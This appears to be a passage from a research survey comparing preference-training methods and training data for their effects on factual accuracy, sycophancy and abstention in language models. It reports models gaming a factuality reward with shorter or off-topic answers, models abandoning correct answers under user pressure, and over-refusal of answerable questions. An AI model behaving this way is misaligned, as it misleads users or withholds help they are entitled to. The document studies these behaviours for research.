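*Style-Debiased DPO* trained models with DPO, IPO, KTO and a length-corrected DPO on the same preference pairs, then tested whether they could answer questions about stories from memory. The methods' best checkpoints had similar scores, but IPO's final checkpoint scored about 10 points lower, so stopping at the wrong time lowered accuracy far more than choosing the wrong loss. IPO uses a fixed target intended to prevent this kind of overtraining. The experiment used only one seed, so the drop may not be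 typical of IPO.

Long answers need a different kind of test. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. The usual measure is precision, the share of claims that the search supports. Precision favors short answers, whereas a judge who values completeness favors long ones. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 100%, while an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 80%.

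Models learn to exploit this. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, their models wrote shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led to another trick. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w.$$

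$T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number that the search supports, and $w$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. GRPO with this reward cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. A change in answer length can't explain both improvements.

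Chen and colleagues also trained SFT and DPO models as baselines, but the setup doesn't isolate the algorithm. Their DPO pairs contrasted answers with high and low precision and nearly equal length, so DPO received no direct reward for detail or relevance. GRPO also learned from fresh answers throughout training. (Their version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec found harmful to calibration.)

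GRPO itself may not explain the improvement in accuracy. On the same six tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek also trained with GRPO, had a hallucination rate 10 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at math and code doesn't target factual accuracy. The two models differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the view that the reward matters more than the algorithm.

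### Variation from seeds and learning rates

Two training runs with the same algorithm and data can differ just because of the random seed. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO three times. The average hallucination rate was 41.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so single runs typically differ from the average by about 1.2 points. The earlier figure for GSM8K was 2.3 points. Both figures are larger than KTO's average lead over DPO on TruthfulQA but too small to explain the 13-point spread between the best and worst of the nine methods on Mistral 7B after SFT.

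Learning rates can matter much more than the choice of algorithm. *SimPO* trained Llama 3 8B Instruct at three learning rates and tested it with ZeroEval, which gives the model no example questions. An AlpacaEval chat score is included for comparison.

| Model | Chat score | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
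| SimPO, rate 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from the middle value lowered MMLU by more than 7 points. All nine algorithms were within 1.6 points of each other on MMLU when they started from this model, although that test used a different format. The highest rate also gave the best chat score, and the team released that version. Tuning each algorithm for chat quality before comparing them can therefore lead to a damaging setting for one algorithm and a harmless one for another. The danger was much smaller with Gemma 2 9B, where rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000001 changed MMLU by less than a point.

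Whether such damage is visible depends on the test format. What appears to be the same released model scored 66.5% on MMLU with five example questions in the prompt, barely below the 67.1% it scored before training. Some of the loss without examples may come from failing to follow the answer format, but a user would still get the wrong answer. The TruthfulQA comparisons above relied on the probabilities models assigned to ready-made answers, so they could have missed errors that appear only when a model writes its own.

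## Controlled comparisons of sycophancy

Sycophancy has had a better-controlled comparison than calibration or factual accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) trained the same SFT model on the same preference data with each of seven preference losses. All seven made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Changing which models wrote the training responses had a larger effect than changing the loss.

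Earlier evidence conflicted on whether preference training causes sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues also describe a 2023 rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's models, in which the base models showed little or no sycophancy and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

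### Seven losses on the same data

Blank and colleagues used a two-turn test in which the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects, and the model answers again. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook contradicts the answer, and none suggests a different one. All 49 models in the study answer the 1,000 questions correctly when first asked, so the sycophancy rate is the share of readable second answers that are wrong. Only 7% of MMLU questions met this condition, and they tend to be easy. Models may well abandon correct answers more often on harder questions.

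They began with OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer releases a version after each training stage. Its rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. The effect of DPO depended heavily on the wording of the objection, with the DPO model's rate ranging from zero to 92% across the 11 objections.

To find out whether DPO in particular was responsible, they trained the SFT model again on OLMo 3's DPO data with KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and two versions of anchored preference optimization (APO), a relative of DPO that controls whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls. APO-Zero raises it, while APO-Down lowers it but lowers the rejected response's probability more. The table also gives results for six extra objections that name a wrong option ("But isn't the answer B?"), and the last column covers all 17 objections.

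| Training after SFT | Gives in, no option named | Gives in, wrong option named | Unreadable second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% | 2% |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 98.2% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 97.8% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 98.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 96.9% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 98.1% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 93.0% | 0% |
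| APO-Down | 44.5% | 94.1% | 49% |

All six alternatives to DPO reached or exceeded its sycophancy rate. SFT on the chosen responses produced 46% of DPO's increase, so about half of the effect seems to depend on the rejected responses.

The ranking of the seven losses is less reliable. The rates leave out unreadable answers, which were common for IPO and made up half of APO-Down's. ORPO's rate would still be higher than DPO's even if every unreadable answer from the DPO model had been wrong. But ORPO was trained at eight times DPO's learning rate, and the paper reports only one run per loss, so the difference may not come from the loss itself.

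When the user named a wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, which left little room for any algorithm to make it worse. The finding that DPO more than doubles sycophancy therefore applies only to objections that don't suggest another answer. Blank and colleagues say that the choice of objections doesn't affect their conclusions because the models mostly keep the same ranking, but the increase for OLMo 3 disappears when the user names a wrong option.

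*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to match the views of particular groups and compared SFT with DPO across 52 combinations of model and group. SFT led to less sycophancy than DPO on social measures, such as how often a model validates the user's feelings, but about the same amount on factual measures.

The "IPO" run in the table almost certainly used the identity loss, the squared-error method described earlier, although Blank and colleagues cite a paper on a different method. That paper, *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025), proposes *implicit* preference optimization, in which a model labels its own responses by its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether each one is suitable, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. This method creates labels and has no loss of its own, so it can't be what Blank and colleagues swapped in for DPO on existing pairs.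 Their settings for the run use a parameter name from TRL, a training library, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses "ipo" for the identity loss. The run probably also added an SFT term and used no reference model, so it is not a clean test of whether ordinary IPO's fixed target limits sycophancy.

### Changing who writes the responses

OLMo 3's DPO data has two main parts, each with 125,000 pairs. In the delta-learning part, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. DPO gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1% on the judged pairs alone and 38.1% on the delta-learning pairs alone, according to the paper's detailed results, though the main text gives the second figure as 35%.

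Reversing the delta-learning labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, cut the rate to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the SFT model. Both runs used the same loss and responses. But the reversed model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option, and its accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39%, compared with 56% for the SFT model. Part of that drop came from answers that exceeded the test's 16-token limit.

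Tülu 3 8B, whose official DPO data came entirely from judged pairs, gives the clearest contrast. Its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT model with DPO on the same prompts, but with new chosen and rejected responses written by the two Qwen models. This raised the rate to 27.0%, and DPO on OLMo 3's data raised it to 28.6%. So the same algorithm, starting from the same model, lowered sycophancy with one set of responses and more than doubled it with another.

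They suspected that the student was picking up the difference in sycophancy between its teachers. Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time on their test and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. To check, they trained 15 more students on responses from other pairs of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. The log ratio of the teachers' rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, predicted the student's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76, where $s_C$ is the rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen responses and $s_R$ is the other teacher's rate.

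The teachers' sizes explain the results at least as well as their sycophancy does. The log-ratio of the sizes has an $R^2$ of about 0.82, calculated from the rates in the paper and the models' advertised sizes. Much of both correlations comes from the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B. Without those pairs, $R^2$ falls to about 0.18 for the teachers' sycophancy and 0.50 for their sizes.

The most useful pairs for separating the two explanations are those in which the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and they disagree:

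- Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B (6.7% against 5.3%). The student reached 24.5% when the 14B model wrote the chosen responses and 6.6% when the 4B model did, so the larger teacher produced the more sycophantic student.

- OLMo 2 7B is much more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B (46.4% against 27.1%). The student reached 17.9% when the 7B model wrote the chosen responses and 11.9% when the 32B model did, which fits Blank and colleagues' explanation.

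The choice of teachers clearly matters a great deal, but it is less clear that the student inherits the teachers' own sycophancy. The student might instead learn a broader difference between large and small models that happens to include giving in to objections.

### How ordinary pairs can pass on a trait

Either way, a contrastive loss can transmit a difference that isn't visible in any one example. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, one from each teacher, the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

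$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$ as the reward. The labels therefore favor anything that $C$ is more likely than $R$ to write, whether or not it improves the response. The ideal DPO model multiplies each response's reference probability by $(p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$ and rescales.

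SFT on the chosen responses pulls the student toward $C$ but does not push it past $C$. The DPO formula multiplies in the difference between the teachers, so the student can overshoot both of them. This happened with the delta-learning pairs, where the student's rate of 38.1% was nearly three times that of Qwen3-32B.

The difference within each pair can be tiny. Suppose a phrase appears in 52% of $C$'s responses and 48% of $R$'s. Nobody reading a few hundred pairs would notice, but over 125,000 pairs the phrase appears in about 65,000 chosen responses and 60,000 rejected ones, a gap about 20 times larger than chance would typically produce. If the same internal features affect both the model's use of this phrase and how it responds to objections, training on the phrase will also change how it responds to objections. This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has identified the features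 that carry the trait in OLMo 3's data.

Blank and colleagues ruled out the alternative explanation that the data openly rewards agreement. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects the model on a fact in only 11 of roughly 260,000. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's position. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to rewards that favor agreement, but on this evidence, sycophancy rose even though the reward in OLMo 3's data favors correcting the user.

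Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. In the preference data of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, chosen responses lay further toward agreement on average than rejected ones. Yet Tülu 3's DPO stage lowered sycophancy on Blank and colleagues' test, so this measure doesn't reliably predict how training will change sycophancy.

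Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering OLMo 3's preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference inside the model between the chosen and rejected responses matched the change DPO had made to the model, then removed the highest-ranked pairs. Removing as many as 60,000 barely affected sycophancy, although in earlier work removing the top 30,000 had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

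Their results on dataset size make this less surprising. DPO on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave these rates:

| Pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

75,000 pairs are enough to match the official DPO model, so a filter that leaves 200,000 pairs in place could fail even if it ranks the pairs quite well.

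A second method was meant to concentrate sycophancy instead of removing it. It selected the 25,000 pairs whose chosen responses became relatively more likely when the model was told to yield to social pressure. Models trained on these pairs scored less than three points higher on sycophancy than models trained on random pairs, and no higher under OLMo 3's own settings. The same method found a more sycophantic subset in an older collection of preference data, so it can work when the signal is concentrated in particular examples.

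### The same models under other tests

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 with rebuttals to correct answers, questions on which the user had stated an opinion, and requests for personal advice. The rebuttals grew more forceful over four steps and included arguments and citations. The table compares their results with Blank and colleagues'. All figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

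| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, objection without an option (Blank) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, objection naming an option (Blank) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, escalating rebuttals (Yang) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, opinions (Yang) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, personal advice (Yang) | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, objection without an option (Blank) | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
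| Tülu 3 8B, objection naming an option (Blank) | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, escalating rebuttals (Yang) | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, opinions (Yang) | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, personal advice (Yang) | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The large jump in OLMo 3's sycophancy after DPO appears on only one of the five tests. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose most during RLVR, by 11.7 points, which a study of preference losses alone would miss. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after DPO on four tests but more sycophantic on the opinion test. SmolLM3, a third model, was trained with APO instead of DPO. Its sycophancy fell on two of Yang and colleagues' tests and stayed the same on the other. APO had raised sycophancy on OLMo 3's data, so APO, like DPO, can raise or lower it.

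Yang and colleagues are right that much of the sycophancy is already present after SFT. But they also point out that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had gone through preference training, so that training could be the source of some of the sycophancy learned in SFT.

Overconfidence further complicates these comparisons. Yao and colleagues separate how far a user's suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The right option leads by $\ln 8=2.1$ in log-odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 3 toward the wrong option will change the model's answer. If training changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.005, the lead becomes 5.3 and the same shift no longer changes the answer. The model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion moves it just as much, and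 it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

In the five model families they tested, post-training multiplied this lead by about 2 to 20. An algorithm that makes a model overconfident can therefore do well on tests that put the user's suggestion in the question. Confidence protects a model much less when the user disagrees with an answer it has already given. Post-trained models adopted a wrong suggestion on 12–52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

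Yao and colleagues also tested a bare objection, as Blank and colleagues had, and got a similar result for Tülu 3. Its SFT version gave in most often, and its DPO version gave in less. OLMo 2 gave in more often after each training stage. The base models they could test mostly kept their answers. This may explain part of the old dispute, since agreement with a claim in the prompt seems to come from pretraining, and giving in to an objection from later training.

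*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) complicates that division. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models by writing a moral verdict into the model's first answer and then having the user object. In most lines, models abandoned the verdict under pressure even before post-training. After its full training, the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict less often than the base model did. Planting the verdict may have affected this result, since a base model may be less likely to stick to an answer it wouldn't have given.

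They also found that preference training can change which questions a model gives in on, even when the average rate hardly moves. After they allowed for verdicts that change without any pressure, using Tülu 3 8B's DPO version to predict where the final model would yield removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for another model trained from the same base. Two algorithms with the same average rate could therefore fail on quite different questions.

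### No comparison with PPO

Blank and colleagues didn't test PPO or any other form of reinforcement learning from preferences, and they trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured only one kind of sycophancy, so their result doesn't show how the seven losses affect flattery or agreement with opinions.

In theory, PPO should pass on the same trait, because a reward model trained on the delta-learning pairs would also learn $\log(p_C/p_R)$. But a well-regularized reward model might learn the obvious difference in quality between a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one and miss subtler differences. Training the same SFT model with PPO on these pairs would test this, but nobody seems to have published this experiment.

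The nearest comparison is a personal blog post, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, in which the blogger deliberately made a model sycophantic and then tried to repair it. GRPO lowered the model's sycophancy score to 0.169 and SimPO to 0.176, while IPO did worst of the preference losses. However, GRPO learned from a reward model and the others from fixed preference pairs, and the 0.007 gap between GRPO and SimPO on one model means little.

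A later post in the series, *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, is more informative because it compares training methods on the same data. A larger model rewrote the sycophantic answers to follow seven written rules. Training on the rewrites by imitation gave a sycophancy score of 0.348, while a contrastive loss gave 0.166. If that holds up, contrastive training strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, and can remove sycophancy as effectively as it can add it.

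Reinforcement learning can also increase or reduce sycophancy, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found using GRPO with opposing rubrics. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), however, a model trained using a simple version of GRPO with a reward designed to reduce sycophancy improved at first, then drifted far from its reference model and collapsed into very short answers. Setting a minimum answer length stabilized the training.

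## Controlled comparisons of hedging and abstention

How often a model admits ignorance depends partly on the algorithm. In the two experiments closest to a matched comparison, SFT on examples of declining to answer made models decline more often than DPO did. In at least one of the two, the SFT model also declined many more questions it could have answered. Changing the reward to give credit for "I don't know" has a larger effect than changing the algorithm. No published study seems to compare the algorithms' effects on hedging.

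### Two error rates

A model that adds "I'm not certain" to every answer never makes a confident false statement, but users can't tell from the phrase which answers are more likely to be wrong. Counting hedges doesn't reveal this problem. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an extreme case, a small model trained on Classical Chinese texts, which are full of polite formulas for professing ignorance. The model learned the formulas but didn't express significantly more uncertainty about topics outside its training texts than about topics they covered.

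A useful measure of abstention has to count two kinds of error. The false-answer rate is how often a model answers when it doesn't know the answer, and the false-refusal rate is how often it declines when it does. If a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and would get the other 40 wrong, the false-answer rate is the share of those 40 that it answers, and the false-refusal rate is the share of the 60 that it declines.

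| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 10 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 75% | 75% |
| False-answer rate | 18/40 = 45% | 10/40 = 25% |
| False-refusal rate | 6/60 = 10% | 30/60 = 50% |

The models are equally accurate when they answer, but Model B declines half of the questions it could answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a 0% rate of wrong answers and a 100% rate of declining questions it could answer correctly. The equivalent errors for hedging are stating wrong answers without a hedge and hedging correct ones.

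### SFT, DPO, PPO and best-of-10 on the same questions

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. In the training data, they paired each known question with one of the model's own right answers and each unknown question with a fixed sentence declining to answer.

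SFT used all of this data. For the other methods, the researchers ran SFT on half of it and built preference pairs from the resulting model's responses to the other half. For known questions, they marked a correct answer as chosen and the refusal as rejected. For unknown questions, they marked the refusal as chosen and a wrong answer as rejected. DPO trained on these pairs directly, while PPO and best-of-10 sampling used a reward model trained on the same pairs.

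The table gives results on 11,313 test questions, 45% of them known. A truthful response is either a right answer or a refusal of an unknown question. The last column covers Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, only 25% of which were known.

| Method | False answers | False refusals | Truthful, TriviaQA | Truthful, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 46% | about 35% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
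| SFT | 16% | 43% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 30% | about 24% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 26% | about 30% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Best-of-10 | 26% | about 25% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The false-refusal rates marked "about" are estimates. They assume that each method got unknown questions right as often as SFT did when it answered them, roughly a third of the time. A method can get unknown questions right because a question counts as unknown even if nine out of ten samples are right. The main result, that SFT has the highest false-refusal rate of the four trained methods, would hold unless one of the others got more than 70% of unknown questions right.

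Cheng and colleagues conclude that SFT makes the model too conservative and that preference optimization mitigates this. That is fair, but models trained with preference methods also answered more questions when they didn't know the answer. Which error matters more depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, where the model didn't know most of the answers, SFT produced the highest share of truthful responses among the methods in the table.

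The difference may come from the training setup rather than the losses. SFT used 200 times DPO's learning rate and ran for up to ten epochs, while DPO ran for one. The fixed refusal could also have favored declining, because it always starts with the same word while answers start in many ways. A model that assigned equal probability to refusing and answering would usually decline if decoding picked the most likely first token.

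Small choices in the setup, including the labels, mattered as much as the algorithm. The DPO loss included an SFT term with a weight of 0.01. Without it, truthful responses on TriviaQA fell from 77.9% to 66.1%, because the scoring searched for an exact refusal sentence that the model sometimes failed to reproduce. When the researchers ran SFT on Llama 2 with data showing what other models knew, false refusals rose from 43% to 61% with Mistral 7B's data and 81% with Baichuan 2's.

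### Unanswerable questions about images

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) include ORPO and SimPO in a newer comparison, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They gave three vision-language models 900 questions that the accompanying images can't settle, such as questions with false premises. The table shows the share each model declined without being instructed to.

| Model | Before | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
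|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

SFT again led to more refusals than DPO in all three models. ORPO's results were close to SFT's, which makes sense because its loss includes the SFT loss. DPO's effect varied widely between models. It had little effect on InternVL3 8B but came close to SFT on Qwen, so the conclusion about DPO would have depended on the model if only one of them had been studied.

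SimPO's weak effect may come from a lower learning rate. *MoHoBench* (2025), which introduced these questions and trained models with the same methods, set SimPO's learning rate at a tenth of DPO's and a twentieth of SFT's. If Suresh and colleagues used similar settings, the ranking of methods in their table partly reflects differences in learning rate.

Some refusals were not true abstentions, because the response also attempted an answer. Such responses made up as much as 33% of InternVL3 2B's responses after ORPO and 31% after SFT. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but this was an easy test for false refusals, since a model could pass it and still decline many specific questions that the image does answer.

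Across both experiments, all four models declined to answer more often after SFT on refusals than after DPO. This is the only consistent difference in this evidence, and neither experiment equalized how far each method moved the models. Neither included KTO, and only Cheng and colleagues tested PPO, whose error rates were close to DPO's.

### Reinforcement learning that gives no credit for declining

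As Kalai and colleagues argued, a reward that counts only correct answers encourages guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on competition math, giving one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. All four models declined unanswerable questions less often after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

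They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these problems by, for example, deleting a necessary fact. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined 79%, up from none. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85% for Qwen and from 83% to 79% for Llama. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that removing unanswerable questions from training largely eliminated refusals and raised accuracy on answerable questions.

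Song and colleagues also argue that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because refusals rose on SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But all five answerable test sets were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware, so the result doesn't show that the model can distinguish answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

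The reward itself can encourage false refusals. Suppose a model thinks a problem has a chance $q$ of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it is answerable. Declining earns $q$ points on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so declining pays whenever

$$p<\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $q$ is the share of unanswerable problems in training. When that share is 10%, the model should decline only if it has less than an 11% chance of solving the problem. At 30% the threshold is 43%, and at 50% the model should decline any problem it isn't certain to solve. Real models can partly tell the problems apart, but the results fit this pattern. With half of the training problems unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average accuracy on answerable math fell from about 36% to 25%.

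Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO throughout and changed only the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. One reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for declining to answer. The table also includes their SFT and DPO baselines.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
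|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| SFT, with unknown questions relabeled "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| GRPO, no credit for declining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Changing one number in GRPO's reward halved wrong answers and lowered correct answers by less than four points. Changing the training labels also affected abstention under SFT, where relabeling the questions the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts raised refusals from zero to 18.5%.

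The reward for declining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores $1$, a wrong answer scores $-1$ and declining scores $a$, a model with probability $p$ of being correct should answer when $p-(1-p)>a$, or $p>(1+a)/2$. The threshold is 25% for $a=-0.5$, 50% for $a=0$ and 75% for $a=0.5$. Wei and colleagues tried all three values, and the models declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, respectively.

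They also conclude that GRPO beats DPO because it learns from fresh responses. The improvement over the first three rounds of iterative DPO supports this, though wrong answers rose from 29.5% to 33.9% in the fourth. But GRPO also received a numerical reward for every response, while DPO learned only which of two responses was better, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole gap.

Released models suggest that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this kind of damage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abstain when they should, counting clear caveats as abstention. Tülu 3 8B abstained in 43% of these cases after SFT, 53% after DPO and 51% after RLVR. The rates for the 70B version were 57%, 67% and 66%. The paper emphasizes the decline after RLVR, but it's only one or two points, and the AI judge disagreed with human labels on 12% of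 responses.

Correct abstention dropped much more in two models trained to reason at length. Llama 3.3 70B abstained correctly 66% of the time, but the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 46% of the time. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 71% to 43% after similar training. Both models learned to reason through SFT on examples written by another model, so imitating these examples is enough to suppress abstention. The models' reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

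### Hedging in words

DPO can teach a model to sound unsure when it is wrong, if the preference pairs reward this. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They removed the answer from each response so that a second model, acting as a listener, had to accept or reject it mainly on how confident it sounded. They ranked correct responses that were accepted and wrong responses that were rejected highest, followed by correct responses that were rejected, then wrong responses that were accepted.

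The control used DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was right and the rejected answer was wrong. The table gives the share of test questions that each model left unanswered.

| Starting model | Before | DPO, pairs by correctness | DPO, pairs by listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.8% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 13.2% | 9.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 12.9% | 12.2% | 32.8% |
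| Mistral 7B, chat | 13.8% | 5.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 2.9% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 2.3% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

For four of the six models, the listener pairs greatly increased abstention, even though every response in the training data contained an answer. The Llama 3 chat models abstained slightly less with the listener pairs than with the correctness pairs. So the same algorithm can raise abstention a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the pairs and the starting model.

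The effect also appeared with people. Five annotators judged answers to trivia questions that they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 of the Mistral base model's 42 responses without a right answer, but only 17 of 41 after the listener training. They rejected 6 of 37 right answers before the training and 7 of 37 after. The trained model had evidently not just become vaguer, since the annotators would then have rejected more of its right answers. In a hand-coded sample of 100 responses, it hedged more often and gave more details when it was right. The human test didn't include a model trained on the correctness pairs, so it can't show how much the listener added.

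Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used only DPO, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted uncertainty phrases after DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on the same preference data. The effect of the choice of algorithm on hedging is therefore untested. Ordinary preference data penalizes hedges only slightly, so the effect may depend on how much each algorithm amplifies a weak preference. A proper test would count hedges separately for right and wrong answers, because a total count would not show which answers had lost them.

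## Experiments that keep the algorithm and change the data

If the data explains most of the differences between trained models, changing the dataset while keeping the algorithm should affect truthfulness more than the reverse. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested both changes on the same model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Truthfulness varied by 13 to 17 points between datasets, while switching from DPO to PPO changed it by 2.5 points on average.

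### Fourteen datasets under DPO

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, on 14 public preference datasets. They reported factuality and truthfulness separately. They measured factuality as accuracy on MMLU, and truthfulness as the share of the model's free-form TruthfulQA answers that trained classifiers rated both truthful and informative.

Factuality hardly changed with any of the datasets: it was 55.4% before DPO and between 54.7% and 55.7% afterwards. Truthfulness varied more, starting at 56.6% and ending between 54.7% and 69.3%, depending on the dataset.

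For five of the datasets, they also trained a reward model on the same pairs and ran PPO with it. To reduce computation, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for both algorithms.

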